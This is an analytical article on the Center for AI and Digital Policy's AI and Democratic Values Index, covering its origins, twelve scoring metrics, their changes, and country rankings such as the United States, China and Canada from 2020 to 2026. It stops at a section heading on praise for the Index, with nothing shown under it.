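# The AI and Democratic Values Index of the Center for AI and Digital Policy

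## The origins of the Index and its first edition in 2020

The AI and Democratic Values Index ("the Index") is a report that describes and grades national governments' artificial intelligence policies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research organisation in Washington, publishes it. For each country, CAIDP's researchers write a chapter on the relevant laws, strategies and controversies. They then answer twelve fixed questions about how well the government's conduct fits human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and the total score places the country in one of five tiers.

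April Yoder, the editor-in-chief, presented the sixth edition in Washington on 9 April 2026, at the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable*. Marc Rotenberg (2026) reports in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* that the edition covers 90 countries and has 1,739 pages, 8,546 footnotes and 1,483 contributors. Rotenberg, a lawyer and long-time privacy advocate, founded the Center and is its executive director.

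The first edition was called the AI Social Contract Index, and CAIDP has since called the report AIDV, the CAIDP Index and the CAIDP AI Index. Stanford University's AI Index is a different publication. Until 2025, CAIDP labelled each edition by the year it covered, so the "2023" Index came out in 2024. CAIDP's later pages place the first edition in 2021, but that edition's preface is dated December 2020. The table uses the year of publication, and its figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025).

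| Edition published in | Countries | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 23 named researchers |
| 2022 | 50 | more than 100 |
| 2023 | 75 | more than 200 |
| 2024 | 80 | more than 500 |
| 2025 | 80 | more than 1,000 |
| 2026 | 90 | 1,483 |

### The model: "Privacy and Human Rights"

The idea for the Index is older than the current interest in AI. In the preface to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg traced it to "Privacy and Human Rights", a series of surveys in which privacy advocates compared surveillance and data protection around the world. Simon Davies, the founder of the campaign group Privacy International, started the series. The advocates began with the US State Department's annual reports on human rights in each country, which contained a single question on privacy, then added their own questions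 and research.

Their first report was a couple of dozen stapled pages with many typos, and one stack of copies had pages missing. The last edition, in 2006, had more than 1,100 pages and 6,000 footnotes, and the printing house said it could no longer bind the work as one volume. The 2026 Index fills three volumes. Rotenberg dated the start of this work to almost 30 years before 2020, but the bibliography in the same book lists editions only from 1998, under the names of Privacy International and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the American group that Rotenberg left in 2020.

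CAIDP kept most of the early privacy surveys' approach, with heavily footnoted country chapters that compared governments' practices with norms they had already accepted. Those surveys left readers to judge whether a practice was good or bad, and the advocates developed ratings and rankings only over time. The Index had both from its first edition, so CAIDP had to decide at the outset how to score a government's behaviour. Rotenberg described the difficulty in the preface: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." The researchers decided early on to grade the two separately.

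### From Boston to Washington

In the summer of 2020 Nguyen Anh Tuan brought Rotenberg to the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation, a Boston non-profit that Nguyen directed and that Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts, chaired. Nguyen and Rotenberg set up CAIDP there. That September the institute and its sister think tank, the Boston Global Forum, announced a "Social Contract for the AI Age", a statement of aspirations for governments and societies. This explains the first edition's title and why support for the Social Contract was one of the original twelve metrics.

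The research team were all volunteers. They met weekly to go through draft country reports, spent several sessions on the methodology, and changed the questions as they went along. Rotenberg wrote that the project came together in a few months. A Boston Global Forum press release of 30 November, *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020), called it a "year-long assessment", which seems unlikely because the organisation had existed only since the summer. The printed text supports Rotenberg's account, since the list of metrics still contains drafters' notes, such as "[GDPR? / COE+?]" after the question on algorithmic transparency. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *2020*, a review of that year's events, gives the release date as 12 December 2020.

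CAIDP left the institute and incorporated in Washington. On 20 December 2021 it received 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities. It says it takes contributions from individuals and charitable foundations. Its published list of donors includes the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network, the security expert Bruce Schneier and two anonymous donors. No company appears on the list. Two of the named donors, Ivan Fong and Len Kennedy, also sit on the board.

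The Center's revenue and spending are modest. Intellispect, a website that republishes charities' tax data, lists revenue of $258,800 and expenses of $198,300 for 2022. For the 2023 filing year, Lucido's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists revenue of $714,000 and twelve officers, ten of them unpaid.

An organisation of that size could not pay for 90 country reports, so CAIDP relies on its students instead. It runs "AI policy clinics", which are certificate courses of about three months. The certificate grew out of the research group's work on the Index, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *AI Policy Clinics*. The first clinic had a handful of participants, and CAIDP later reported more than 600 applicants for a single round. By October 2025, UMass (2025) was telling its students about a free course, open to undergraduates, that had drawn over 1,500 applications for 400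 places.

In its application form for spring 2026, the Center for AI and Digital Policy required participants in all programmes to contribute research for the Index update and to score at least 70% in a final exam. Those on the advanced programme also lead the country teams and assess other members' work. In the Center's *Spring 2026 Research Group*, team leaders coordinate the researchers, and separate groups handle policy advice and American law.

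This arrangement gives CAIDP people with local knowledge in many countries, which few research institutes could afford. It also means that trainees do much of the research. The total of 1,483 contributors probably includes people from earlier rounds, since a clinic has only about 400 places. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* suggests the same for the 2025 edition, where the whole team came from 120 countries but the 2024 cohort came from just over 80.

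CAIDP has campaigned since its beginning, in addition to grading countries. In a February 2021 letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021) criticised the US National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body, for not even checking whether the United States had carried out the international AI principles it had signed. In August 2023 CAIDP filed a complaint about Zoom's use of AI in video calls with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In May 2025 it urged state attorneys general to resist federal attempts to override state AI laws. The most recent example on its website is a July 2026 court brief defending a Californian law on training data transparency. CAIDP also ran a campaign, AI-Treaty-Now, for an international agreement that it now asks governments to endorse in the Index.

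### The norms behind the grades

That treaty is one of the five international norms, or sets of norms, that have mattered most to the grading. Three were part of the grading in 2020, and CAIDP added the other two once governments had agreed on them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted the OECD AI Principles as a recommendation in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights and democratic values and be transparent and safe, and someone should be accountable for it. The G20 group of large economies adopted the same values a month later, which is why China, Russia and Saudi Arabia count as endorsers.

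The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the United Nations' basic statement of the rights of every person. CAIDP expected many of the coming disputes over AI to concern rights in the declaration, such as privacy and equal treatment.

The Global Privacy Assembly is the worldwide association of data protection authorities, the agencies that enforce privacy law. It adopted a declaration on ethics in AI in 2018 and a resolution setting out twelve accountability measures in 2020. The first measure is to assess an AI system's effect on human rights before developing or using it. The Assembly also adopted resolutions on facial recognition in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

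The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was still a draft when the first edition came out. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021. It covers similar topics to the OECD Principles but places more emphasis on human dignity, inclusion and diversity.

The AI treaty is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, which is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, as Uruguay did in 2025. The other four norms have moral and political weight but are not legally binding.

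### What the first edition covered and found

The stated purpose of the 2020 edition was to document the AI policies of influential countries, devise a way to compare them, and ultimately push governments to keep their promises. CAIDP chose 30 countries: the 25 largest economies by gross domestic product and five "high impact" countries, Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. Rotenberg wrote that the team had relied on objective metrics to choose them. Gross domestic product is such a metric, but the methodology gives no measure of "high impact" beyond the aim of covering the countries likely to matter most for AI policy. Because most countries were chosen by economic size, Rwanda was the only one from Africa. South Africa and Argentina, both members of the G20, were missing.

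CAIDP deliberately left out patents, scientific publications, investment and effects on jobs, which it said were important for "the AI economy" but not for this survey. Rotenberg argued that successes of that kind "often announce themselves" and attract money anyway, whereas it takes more work to assess an AI system that helps to sentence criminals or choose job applicants. CAIDP also did not review private companies, and it discussed autonomous weapons but did not grade countries on them.

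The British chapter describes the kind of case the Index was meant to document. When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, the authorities used an algorithm to estimate the results, and it lowered the grades of nearly 40% of students. The model used each school's past results, so a bright student at a weak school could get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly. The government withdrew it after protests and a legal challenge.

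The most prominent of the seven findings was that the OECD/G20 principles had framed the whole debate. CAIDP argued that, of the hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only this one had significantly shaped what governments did, and more than 50 governments had endorsed it. The principles' influence on practice is much less certain than the number of endorsements, and the book itself contains reasons to doubt it. CAIDP judged that no country had fully implemented the principles and called the OECD's reporting on implementation "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive". According to the British chapter, the policy documents under review did not refer to the principles.

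The finding on data protection law is better supported because it rests on the text of statutes. The enforceable rights people had against automated decisions in 2020 came mostly from privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The Council of Europe's updated privacy convention and a new California privacy act had similar provisions.

CAIDP also reported that facial recognition in public spaces had become one of the most disputed uses of AI. Many campaign groups were calling for a ban, and such groups were especially effective in Europe. Governments wanted to lead the world in AI while cooperating on matters such as public health and climate change. Worries about autonomous weapons persisted, and AI policy was at an early stage but speeding up. *CAIDP Publishes “Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values”*, the center's announcement of the results, cut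 the seven findings to four and named Germany as the top country.

The edition made five recommendations to governments:

1. Establish national AI policies that put democratic values into practice.
2. Let the public take part in making those policies, and create independent oversight of AI systems.
3. Guarantee fairness, accountability and transparency in all AI systems.
4. Keep to these principles when developing, buying and using AI for public services.
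5. Halt the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance.

The first four are broad enough that most governments could agree to them without changing much. In the fifth, CAIDP asked them to stop something specific, going further than the privacy regulators whose resolutions it used as a yardstick. Two months earlier, the Global Privacy Assembly had declined to back a ban. Later lists are more concrete. In 2025, CAIDP asked for worldwide support for the AI treaty, rules on who is liable for harm, a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, and a "Termination Obligation" as part of human oversight.

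## The twelve metrics and how they changed

CAIDP has graded countries in much the same way since 2020, with twelve metrics, three response codes and five tiers. It has replaced at least two of the original metrics and extended another one twice. It has also changed how it decides two of the grades.

### From country report to tier

The Center for AI and Digital Policy described its procedure in a methodology chapter at the back of the first edition. Researchers started with online searches for public material, combining "AI" with words such as "accountability", "privacy" and "legislation". They consulted official documents first, and also used news reports and the work of independent organisations to check whether a government was keeping its promises. They then wrote a narrative report on each country, which the team reviewed. According to lecture slides by Rotenberg (2021), 25 outside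 reviewers also took part.

The team could read twelve languages, including Mandarin, Russian, Turkish and Uyghur, but preferred sources in English. The twelve did not include Portuguese, Arabic, Dutch or Polish, although Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and Poland were among the 30 countries. The researchers translated some texts with DeepL or Google Translate and marked these in the footnotes. CAIDP said it respected governments' practice of publishing in their own language, but noted that the lack of an English translation could make independent evaluation harder. The preference for English probably favours governments that publish in it, especially on the metric for public access to documents.

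Each country report ends with a short "Evaluation" that sums up the main findings but does not go through the metrics one by one, so it can be hard to see why a country received a particular code. In the American report, CAIDP called the overall policy process opaque. It also noted that the National Security Commission on AI had tried to keep its deliberations secret, and that a federal court had found the commission in breach of open government laws. The United States still received a Y for access to policy documents and a P for public participation. In its favour, the government published its final policy proposals and federal agencies asked for public comment, but CAIDP did not explain how the researchers weighed this evidence against the criticisms.

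The scoring itself is simple. A Y is worth 1 point, a P is worth 0.5 and an N is worth nothing. All the metrics have equal weight, so:

Score = number of Ys + (0.5 × number of Ps)

The total can range from 0 to 12. The methodology also had a fourth code, U, for cases where implementation was unclear. A U earned no points, but CAIDP could raise the score later if evidence emerged. No country in the printed grid has a U. The maximum still appears to be 12, because *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses an Index score out of 12.

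CAIDP gave no cut-off scores for the tiers in the first edition. It wrote only that it had grouped countries by colour and then into tiers, and that the groups reflected "a normalized distribution" with Tier III in the middle. The ranges below come from the countries' published scores.

| Tier | Scores in the 2020 ranking | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10.5 | 1 |
| II | 8.5 to 9.5 | 9 |
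| III | 6.0 to 7.5 | 11 |
| IV | 5.0 to 5.5 | 6 |
| V | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |

The cutoff between Tiers III and IV must have been between 5.5 and 6.0. The other cutoffs are less certain because no country scored 10, 8, 4.5 or 4. I read "normalized" to mean that CAIDP set the cutoffs after looking at the spread of scores. If so, a country's tier depended partly on how other countries scored.

### The twelve metrics in 2020

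The table lists the original metrics, the criteria for each code, and Germany's result. "Not defined" means CAIDP set no separate criteria for that code.

| Metric | Y | P | N | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement of the OECD AI Principles | Endorsement, directly or through the G20 | Not used | No endorsement | Y (1) |
| 2. Implementation of the OECD AI Principles | Full implementation | Partial implementation | Not defined | P (0.5) |
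| 3. Endorsement of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Endorsement | Saudi Arabia only, for recognising certain obligations | No endorsement | Y (1) |
| 4. Implementation of the Universal Declaration | Wide recognition for defending human rights | Partial compliance | Not defined | Y (1) |
| 5. Public participation in making AI policy | Meaningful opportunities | Opportunities of lower quality | Not defined | Y (1) |
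| 6. Public access to AI policy documents | Documents readily available | Not defined | Not defined | Y (1) |
| 7. Independent oversight of AI | A broad, good-quality mechanism | A narrower or weaker mechanism | Not defined | Y (1) |
| 8. Fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights as goals of national AI policy | Full endorsement | Partial endorsement | Not defined | Y (1) |
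| 9. Legal right to algorithmic transparency | Coverage by EU data protection law or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention | Not defined | Not defined | Y (1) |
| 10. Support for the Universal Guidelines for AI | Not available | Specific limits on some uses of AI | Little AI policy | P (0.5) |
| 11. Support for the Social Contract for AI | Not available | Policies similar to the Social Contract | Little AI policy | P (0.5) |
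| 12. Sponsorship of the Global Privacy Assembly's 2018 and 2020 texts on AI | Both | One | Neither, or no seat in the Assembly | Y (1) |

Germany has nine Ys and three Ps, so its score is 9 + (0.5 × 3) = 10.5. No country could have scored higher, since none met CAIDP's standard for a Y on metric 2, and metrics 10 and 11 concerned texts that governments had no formal way to endorse. More than 60 organisations and 300 experts had backed the Universal Guidelines, a 2018 statement with "red lines" against practices such as scoring citizens and using facial recognition for mass surveillance.

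The reasons for some of Germany's codes are clear. Germany is subject to EU data protection law, which determined its code on metric 9, and its data protection authority had sponsored both texts in metric 12. On metric 6, CAIDP singled out a German website, Plattform Lernende Systeme, for its map of AI developments by region. CAIDP also named Switzerland as a model for public participation, and France as a model for independent oversight by its data protection authority, the CNIL, and its Defender of Rights.

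The first four metrics did little to separate the 30 countries. Twenty-five received a Y on metric 1, 29 received a P on metric 2, and 29 received a Y on metric 3. None received an N on metric 4. China earned three of its five points from these four metrics.

Metric 12 divided the countries much more sharply, with six Ys, three Ps and 21 Ns. CAIDP counted only the authorities that had sponsored the texts, so a country could get an N even if its privacy regulator agreed with them. To address this, CAIDP recommended that the Assembly let members endorse resolutions in later years.

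For Metric 8, CAIDP checked only whether each national AI strategy mentioned the five goals. China, Russia and Turkey received a Y, while Estonia and Poland received an N. For Metric 9, CAIDP believed that people should be able to see the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. It gave a Y wherever the relevant European law applied and left it to a later review to check whether countries had put the right into practice.

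The published totals also contain mistakes. Italy's codes add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Russia's add up to 6.0, but its printed score is 5.0. Using the sums of the codes would leave Italy in Tier II but move Russia from Tier IV to Tier III, where Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore also had 6.0. The printed scores may instead be right and one of the printed codes wrong. Poland has 7.0 in the grid and 6.5 in the ranking, and Turkey has 5.0 and 5.5, but neither difference affects the tier.

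### Bias and private companies

CAIDP did not examine bias in AI systems separately. It argued that the most effective response to bias was for governments to recognise fairness, accuracy and transparency in their policies and then act on them. It listed metrics 1, 2, 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 as covering these principles. Metric 8, the only one whose question contains the word "fairness", is missing from the list, probably by oversight.

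CAIDP acknowledged that the focus, questions and research methods of any survey introduce some bias, and cited Max Weber's 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. It did not discuss which countries the Index's bias might favour. It also did not describe a safeguard such as having two researchers grade the same country separately, which would have been useful for the metrics where choosing between a Y and a P meant judging quality.

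CAIDP left out private companies on the grounds that they must comply with the law and act through democratic institutions. It therefore considered government policy the right measure of what companies do. Companies still appear in the country reports when they are relevant to a government's record. The American evaluation, for example, includes concerns about exports of facial surveillance technology by firms such as Clearview AI. CAIDP also described the work of the European Union, the OECD and the G20 without grading them.

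### Changes to the metrics since 2020

In the second edition, released on 21 February 2022, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) reviewed the earlier ratings and acknowledged the significance of the new UNESCO Recommendation. The press release, excerpted in the World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022), listed the Recommendation, the OECD/G20 principles and the Universal Declaration among the norms on which CAIDP had based the Index.

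CAIDP announced larger changes with the third edition, on 10 April 2023. It wrote in the executive summary that implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation was now one of the key metrics. It is metric 11 in the current list, the place the Social Contract held in 2020. The change replaced a text that no government could formally endorse with one that UNESCO's member states had adopted.

The same edition extended metric 12 to the Global Privacy Assembly's October 2022 *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for Facial Recognition Technology*. Its named co-sponsors include the data protection authorities of Argentina, Colombia, France, Korea, New Zealand, the Philippines and Uruguay. Several of these countries had little chance of credit under the original metric, which covered only two texts.

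In the fourth edition, published on 4 April 2024, the Center for AI and Digital Policy added the Assembly's 2023 resolution on generative AI to Metric 12. The metric now covered four texts, so the 2020 rule, which gave a Y for both texts, a P for one and an N for neither, no longer worked as written.

CAIDP also said that it graded UNESCO implementation in more detail in 2024. It must have done this by refining the criteria, because it still used only Y, P and N on that edition's interactive map. One likely criterion is use of the Readiness Assessment Methodology, UNESCO's procedure for checking how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. In its 2025 release, CAIDP treated countries' use of this procedure as a sign of progress.

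Endorsement of the AI treaty became a metric in 2025 or 2026. It could hardly have been one earlier, since no country could sign the treaty before September 2024. It is now metric 10, the position the Universal Guidelines held in 2020. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* records that the European Union signed on behalf of its 27 members. CAIDP evidently counts each of them, because it reported 41 endorsing countries in April 2025.

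A treaty signature is much easier to verify than a government's sympathy for the Universal Guidelines. But countries earned half a point under the old metric 10 for restricting particular uses of AI, and the current list has no separate metric for such limits. The UNESCO metric may partly cover them, since the Recommendation opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. The treaty already seems to affect results. A 2026 column in Herald Business describes Japan's signature as a significant factor in keeping it in Tier I, and notes that CAIDP has urged Korea, now in Tier II, to sign.

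Rotenberg listed all twelve current metrics in his May 2026 slides. Metrics 1 to 7 and metric 9 cover the same subjects as in 2020, and metric 12 now has the broader name "AI privacy guidance". Metric 8 is listed as public participation, which is already metric 5. This is probably a mistake, and the index probably still has a metric on fairness, accountability and transparency. If the slide is correct, public participation counts for two of the twelve points.

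Rotenberg also wrote that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. The formula alone does not guarantee this, because a country with an N on metric 5 could still score 11, more than Germany did in 2020. Either the threshold for Tier I is now above 11 or CAIDP applies a condition in addition to the total score.

### Two scoring rules from 2023

In 2020, CAIDP relied on Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International to judge whether a country was implementing the Universal Declaration. Since the edition published in 2023, the grade has followed Freedom House status. Presumably, Free earns a Y, Partly Free a P and Not Free an N.

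The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) introduced the rule to make scores more consistent across countries. It treats authoritarian governments more strictly than the old practice did. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia each received a P in 2020, and Rwanda received a Y, but Freedom House classes all four as Not Free. Under the rule, the first three would lose half a point each and Rwanda would lose a full point. The rule also simplified the human rights assessment when several reviewers wanted more detail. CAIDP acknowledged their comments in the same summary.

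The other rule concerns implementation of the OECD AI Principles. No country received a Y for this in 2020. In the 2023 edition, CAIDP gave top marks to Canada, France, Japan and Korea because they had been "central to the development and implementation" of the principles. Japan, for instance, had raised AI governance at the G7 in 2016, which Herald Business says led to the principles.

This test differs from the one in 2020, when CAIDP looked for national projects that put the principles into practice. A country can help write international principles without fully following them at home. The rule gives the four countries half a point more than any country with a P, and half a point was enough to separate Tier III from Tier IV in 2020. The rule also raised the highest possible score, so a 10.5 in a later edition is not equivalent to Germany's 10.5, which was the maximum at the time.

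## The rankings from 2020 to 2026

Germany was the only country in Tier I in 2020, but it dropped off the list of leaders after the second edition. Canada has been among the leaders in each of the five editions after the first. CAIDP's press releases from 2022 to 2025 list the leading countries without their scores, so the table does not show how close the other countries were to them.

| Published | Year covered | Countries | Leading countries |
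|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2020 | 2020 | 30 | Germany |
| 21 February 2022 | 2021 | 50 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
| 10 April 2023 | 2022 | 75 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia |
| 4 April 2024 | 2023 | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 3 April 2025 | 2024 | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 9 April 2026 | 2025 | 90 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

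The six countries in the last row make up Tier I in slides that Rotenberg presented in Toronto in May 2026. France and Germany are in Tier II, and the United States is in Tier III with many Latin American and African countries. Russia, China and India are in Tier IV.

The slides contain some mistakes. For example, they date the African Union's AI strategy to 2025, but the Index's editor had written in Tech Policy Press that the Union adopted it in July 2024. The slides' tiers do fit two outside reports. The Herald Business column puts Japan in Tier I and Korea in Tier II. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, places the United States in the middle of the ranking.

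### Changed policies and changed metrics

Some of the movement at the top of the rankings comes from the index adding countries. Colombia, Slovenia and Norway were not among the 30 countries it covered in 2020, so Germany was not ranked against them that year.

Japan's rise is harder to explain. It scored 8.5 in 2020 and first appeared among the leaders in 2023, when the new rule on implementing the OECD AI Principles gave it an extra half point. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because France got the same half point and had started ahead of Japan, with 9.0, yet it has not appeared among the leaders. Korea was already among them in 2022, before the rule existed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) reports that the researchers revised older scores to reflect the past year's developments, so some of Japan's gain may come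 from new policy.

The United Kingdom and Switzerland probably gained from the new metrics. Both scored 8.5 in 2020, with an N on each of the two metrics that were later replaced by metrics on the AI treaty and the UNESCO Recommendation. Both have signed the treaty, so each should now have a full point where it had none. Signing a treaty is a real policy decision, but it would have added much less to their scores under the old metrics.

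The Netherlands has climbed furthest of the current Tier I countries that were in the first edition. In 2020 it was in Tier III with 7.5 points, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) gave both it and the United Kingdom an N for public participation. If countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I, as Rotenberg wrote, CAIDP must have raised both grades since then. In his slides, he credits the Netherlands with a strong civil society, enforcement of EU data protection law and work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

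Germany is subject to the same EU laws and covered by the same treaty signature as the Netherlands, so the difference between them probably comes from metrics that depend on what each national government does. UNESCO implementation may be one of these. The Netherlands had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment by May 2025, and Germany was not on the list of countries that the Index's editor gave that month. Rotenberg does not explain Germany's place in Tier II in his slides.

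India fell from Tier III in 2020, when it had 6.5 points, to Tier IV in 2026. The rule that ties the human rights grade to Freedom House status may have contributed. India had a Y on that metric in 2020, but Freedom House lowered India's status from Free to Partly Free in 2021, which should lower its score by half a point.

### The United States, China and Canada

The first edition is the best starting point for comparing these three countries because it gives every response code.

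| Metric in 2020 | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OECD AI Principles, endorsement | Y | Y | Y |
| 2. OECD AI Principles, implementation | P | P | P |
| 3. Universal Declaration, endorsement | Y | Y | Y |
| 4. Universal Declaration, implementation | Y | P | Y |
| 5. Public participation | P | P | Y |
| 6. Access to policy documents | Y | P | P |
| 7. Independent oversight | P | N | Y |
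| 8. Fairness and related goals | Y | Y | Y |
| 9. Algorithmic transparency | P | N | P |
| 10. Universal Guidelines | P | N | P |
| 11. Social Contract | N | N | P |
| 12. Global Privacy Assembly texts | N | N | Y |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **5.0** | **9.5** |

The United States was one point short of the lowest score in Tier II. The Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed two executive orders that reflected democratic values and a directive that encouraged federal agencies to adopt safeguards. It criticised the opaque policy process, the lack of a general privacy law and a federal privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission's failure to act on several complaints about companies' use of AI. The gaps in privacy protection probably lowered the grades on metrics 7, 9 and 12. Metric 12 accounts for half of the two-point gap with Canada.

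The American chapter already covered state and city laws in 2020. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, and California had suspended its use in police body cameras. California had also just passed a privacy act that required businesses to give consumers meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The index found no general American law establishing a right to algorithmic transparency, so California's act probably contributed to the P on metric 9.

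CAIDP then reported several years of progress in the United States. In the 2022 release, it wrote that the country had opened up its policy process and embraced "democratic values". The 2023 highlights included the AI Bill of Rights, non-binding principles from the White House. A year later, CAIDP noted new rules for public agencies and American participation in international initiatives. The United States also signed the AI treaty in 2024.

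Rotenberg called the country's 2026 position in Tier III a significant downgrade. He did not name its previous tier, but it was presumably Tier II, since CAIDP had never listed the United States among the leaders. Rotenberg blamed the second Trump administration for the following changes:

- It revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.
- It withdrew from 66 international organisations, including important AI governance bodies.
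- It ended AI safety research programmes at federal agencies.
- It rolled back requirements for algorithmic accountability and transparency.

The 2025 edition covered 2024, so these decisions could first affect the ranking in 2026. I think this is the clearest case of a country changing rank because its policy changed. No known change to the metrics would obviously have lowered the American score, and the new treaty metric should have raised it, because Rotenberg still counts the United States as a signatory. The United States must therefore have lost points on other metrics, such as implementation of the OECD AI Principles, oversight or public participation.

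Whitford suggested that state lawmaking may have helped the United States' standing while the White House turned to deregulation, so the fall might have been larger without the states. If so, Tier III reflects both federal deregulation and continued state lawmaking, and federal policy alone would probably place the country lower.

China was in Tier IV in both 2020 and 2026. In 2020, the researchers objected mainly to the gap between its stated principles and its use of AI. An expert committee set up by the science ministry had published principles that included fairness, privacy and human rights, but the authorities were using facial recognition against the Uyghur minority, and telecom companies had to scan the face of anyone applying for mobile or internet service. A draft privacy law from October 2020 resembled the EU's, but it let the state collect unlimited facial images for public security.

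China has passed a good deal of legislation since then, but CAIDP said in its 2022 release that Chinese regulation left open questions about independent oversight, the subject of metric 7, on which China had an N. CAIDP noted progress on rules for data protection, AI and deepfakes in the 2023 edition, and a package of AI laws in the 2024 edition. In his 2026 slides, Rotenberg describes the latest Chinese regulation as a matter of state control and content moderation, with limited algorithmic transparency.

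China's score may still have changed within Tier IV. The Freedom House rule would have reduced its 2020 total to 4.5, which is between the lowest score in Tier IV and the highest in Tier V. New legislation may have restored some of the lost points, for example on algorithmic transparency.

Canada ranked second in 2020. It had a directive on automated decisions in government, with a questionnaire for assessing each system's risks, and it had founded the Global Partnership on AI with France and other countries. But the Center for AI and Digital Policy found Canada's AI practices "difficult to evaluate". It gave Canada a Y for public participation even though it could not tell whether the government's advisory council on AI had ever met or issued a report.

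Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have set risk-based rules for AI systems, but it failed to pass Parliament. Rotenberg's slides are inconsistent about the bill's status. One slide reports that it failed and attributes Canada's position to "existing strengths" rather than a comprehensive AI law. Others describe the bill as still in progress and list it as a reason for the Tier I ranking.

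The bill's failure probably had little effect on Canada's score because no metric covers whether a country has a general AI law. Canada also benefits from the 2023 rule on the OECD AI Principles, and it has signed the AI treaty. CAIDP recommends that Canada enact the failed bill, ratify the treaty and ensure independent oversight of AI systems. The last recommendation is surprising because Canada had a Y on independent oversight in 2020. Either CAIDP has lowered that grade or a country can receive a Y and still have considerable room for improvement.

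### Headline findings from 2022 to 2026

The second edition found that countries differed widely on data privacy, algorithmic transparency and public participation. In the press release excerpted by the World Privacy Forum, CAIDP's chair, Merve Hickok, described global support for strong regulation but also growing threats to fundamental rights from AI.

The findings in the 2023 executive summary were much less informative, because they repeated the seven findings of 2020 word for word, even describing California's 2020 privacy act as "recently adopted". The Center for AI and Digital Policy did add three recommendations, asking governments to curb autonomous weapons, begin implementing the UNESCO Recommendation and agree on a binding AI convention. In announcing the 2023 edition, the Center still called generative AI an "emerging" policy issue. The following year, it wrote that AI governance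 was moving to "center stage" after the release of generative AI systems.

In 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy put the AI treaty first among the year's developments. A month later, the editor April Yoder and her colleague Christabel Randolph wrote in Tech Policy Press that 64% of the countries with meaningful AI policies were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. They presented this as a correction to the assumption that AI governance is more mature in the European Union and North America.

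The figure is weak evidence for that. They did not define a "meaningful" policy, and 64% of the edition's 80 countries is almost exactly 51. The statistic may therefore just be the share of the Index's countries in those regions. Those regions contain roughly three quarters of the United Nations' members, so by a simple count the Index would underrepresent them.

The list of countries that had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment gave Yoder and Randolph better evidence. Fourteen of the fifteen, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, were outside Europe and North America. This supports their claim that these regions made the most progress on that task, although a country assesses its readiness before it adopts the safeguards themselves.

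The theme of the 2026 edition was the tension between international rules and national sovereignty. Rotenberg put the AI treaty, the UNESCO Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles and a new UN scientific panel on the international side, and national AI laws, requirements to store data within a country, and export controls on AI chips on the side of sovereignty. He considered it legitimate for a government to protect critical infrastructure or ensure people can contest AI decisions in national courts, and he welcomed poorer countries' demands for more say over AI. But he objected to governments that invoke sovereignty to shield surveillance and repression from outside scrutiny.

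Rotenberg also described a "near-universal consensus" on AI and democratic values, which seems too strong. By his count, the treaty had 45 signatories, up from 41 a year earlier. That is less than a quarter of the world's countries, and more than half of the signatories are EU members. In May 2026, he was still asking whether enough countries would ratify the treaty to bring it into force.

The choice of metrics favours the international side of this argument. Seven of the twelve concern international norms: two each for the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration, and one each for the treaty, the UNESCO Recommendation and the privacy regulators' texts. Korea, which had not signed the treaty, passed a national AI law in January 2025 with obligations for high-impact sectors such as healthcare, and then dropped out of Tier I after four editions. Canada signed the treaty and stayed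 in Tier I, although it failed to pass its national law.

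## Who uses the Index, and the objections to it

Researchers and journalists use the Index, and it has received plenty of praise. No government is known to have changed a policy because of its score.

### Praise and the people behind it

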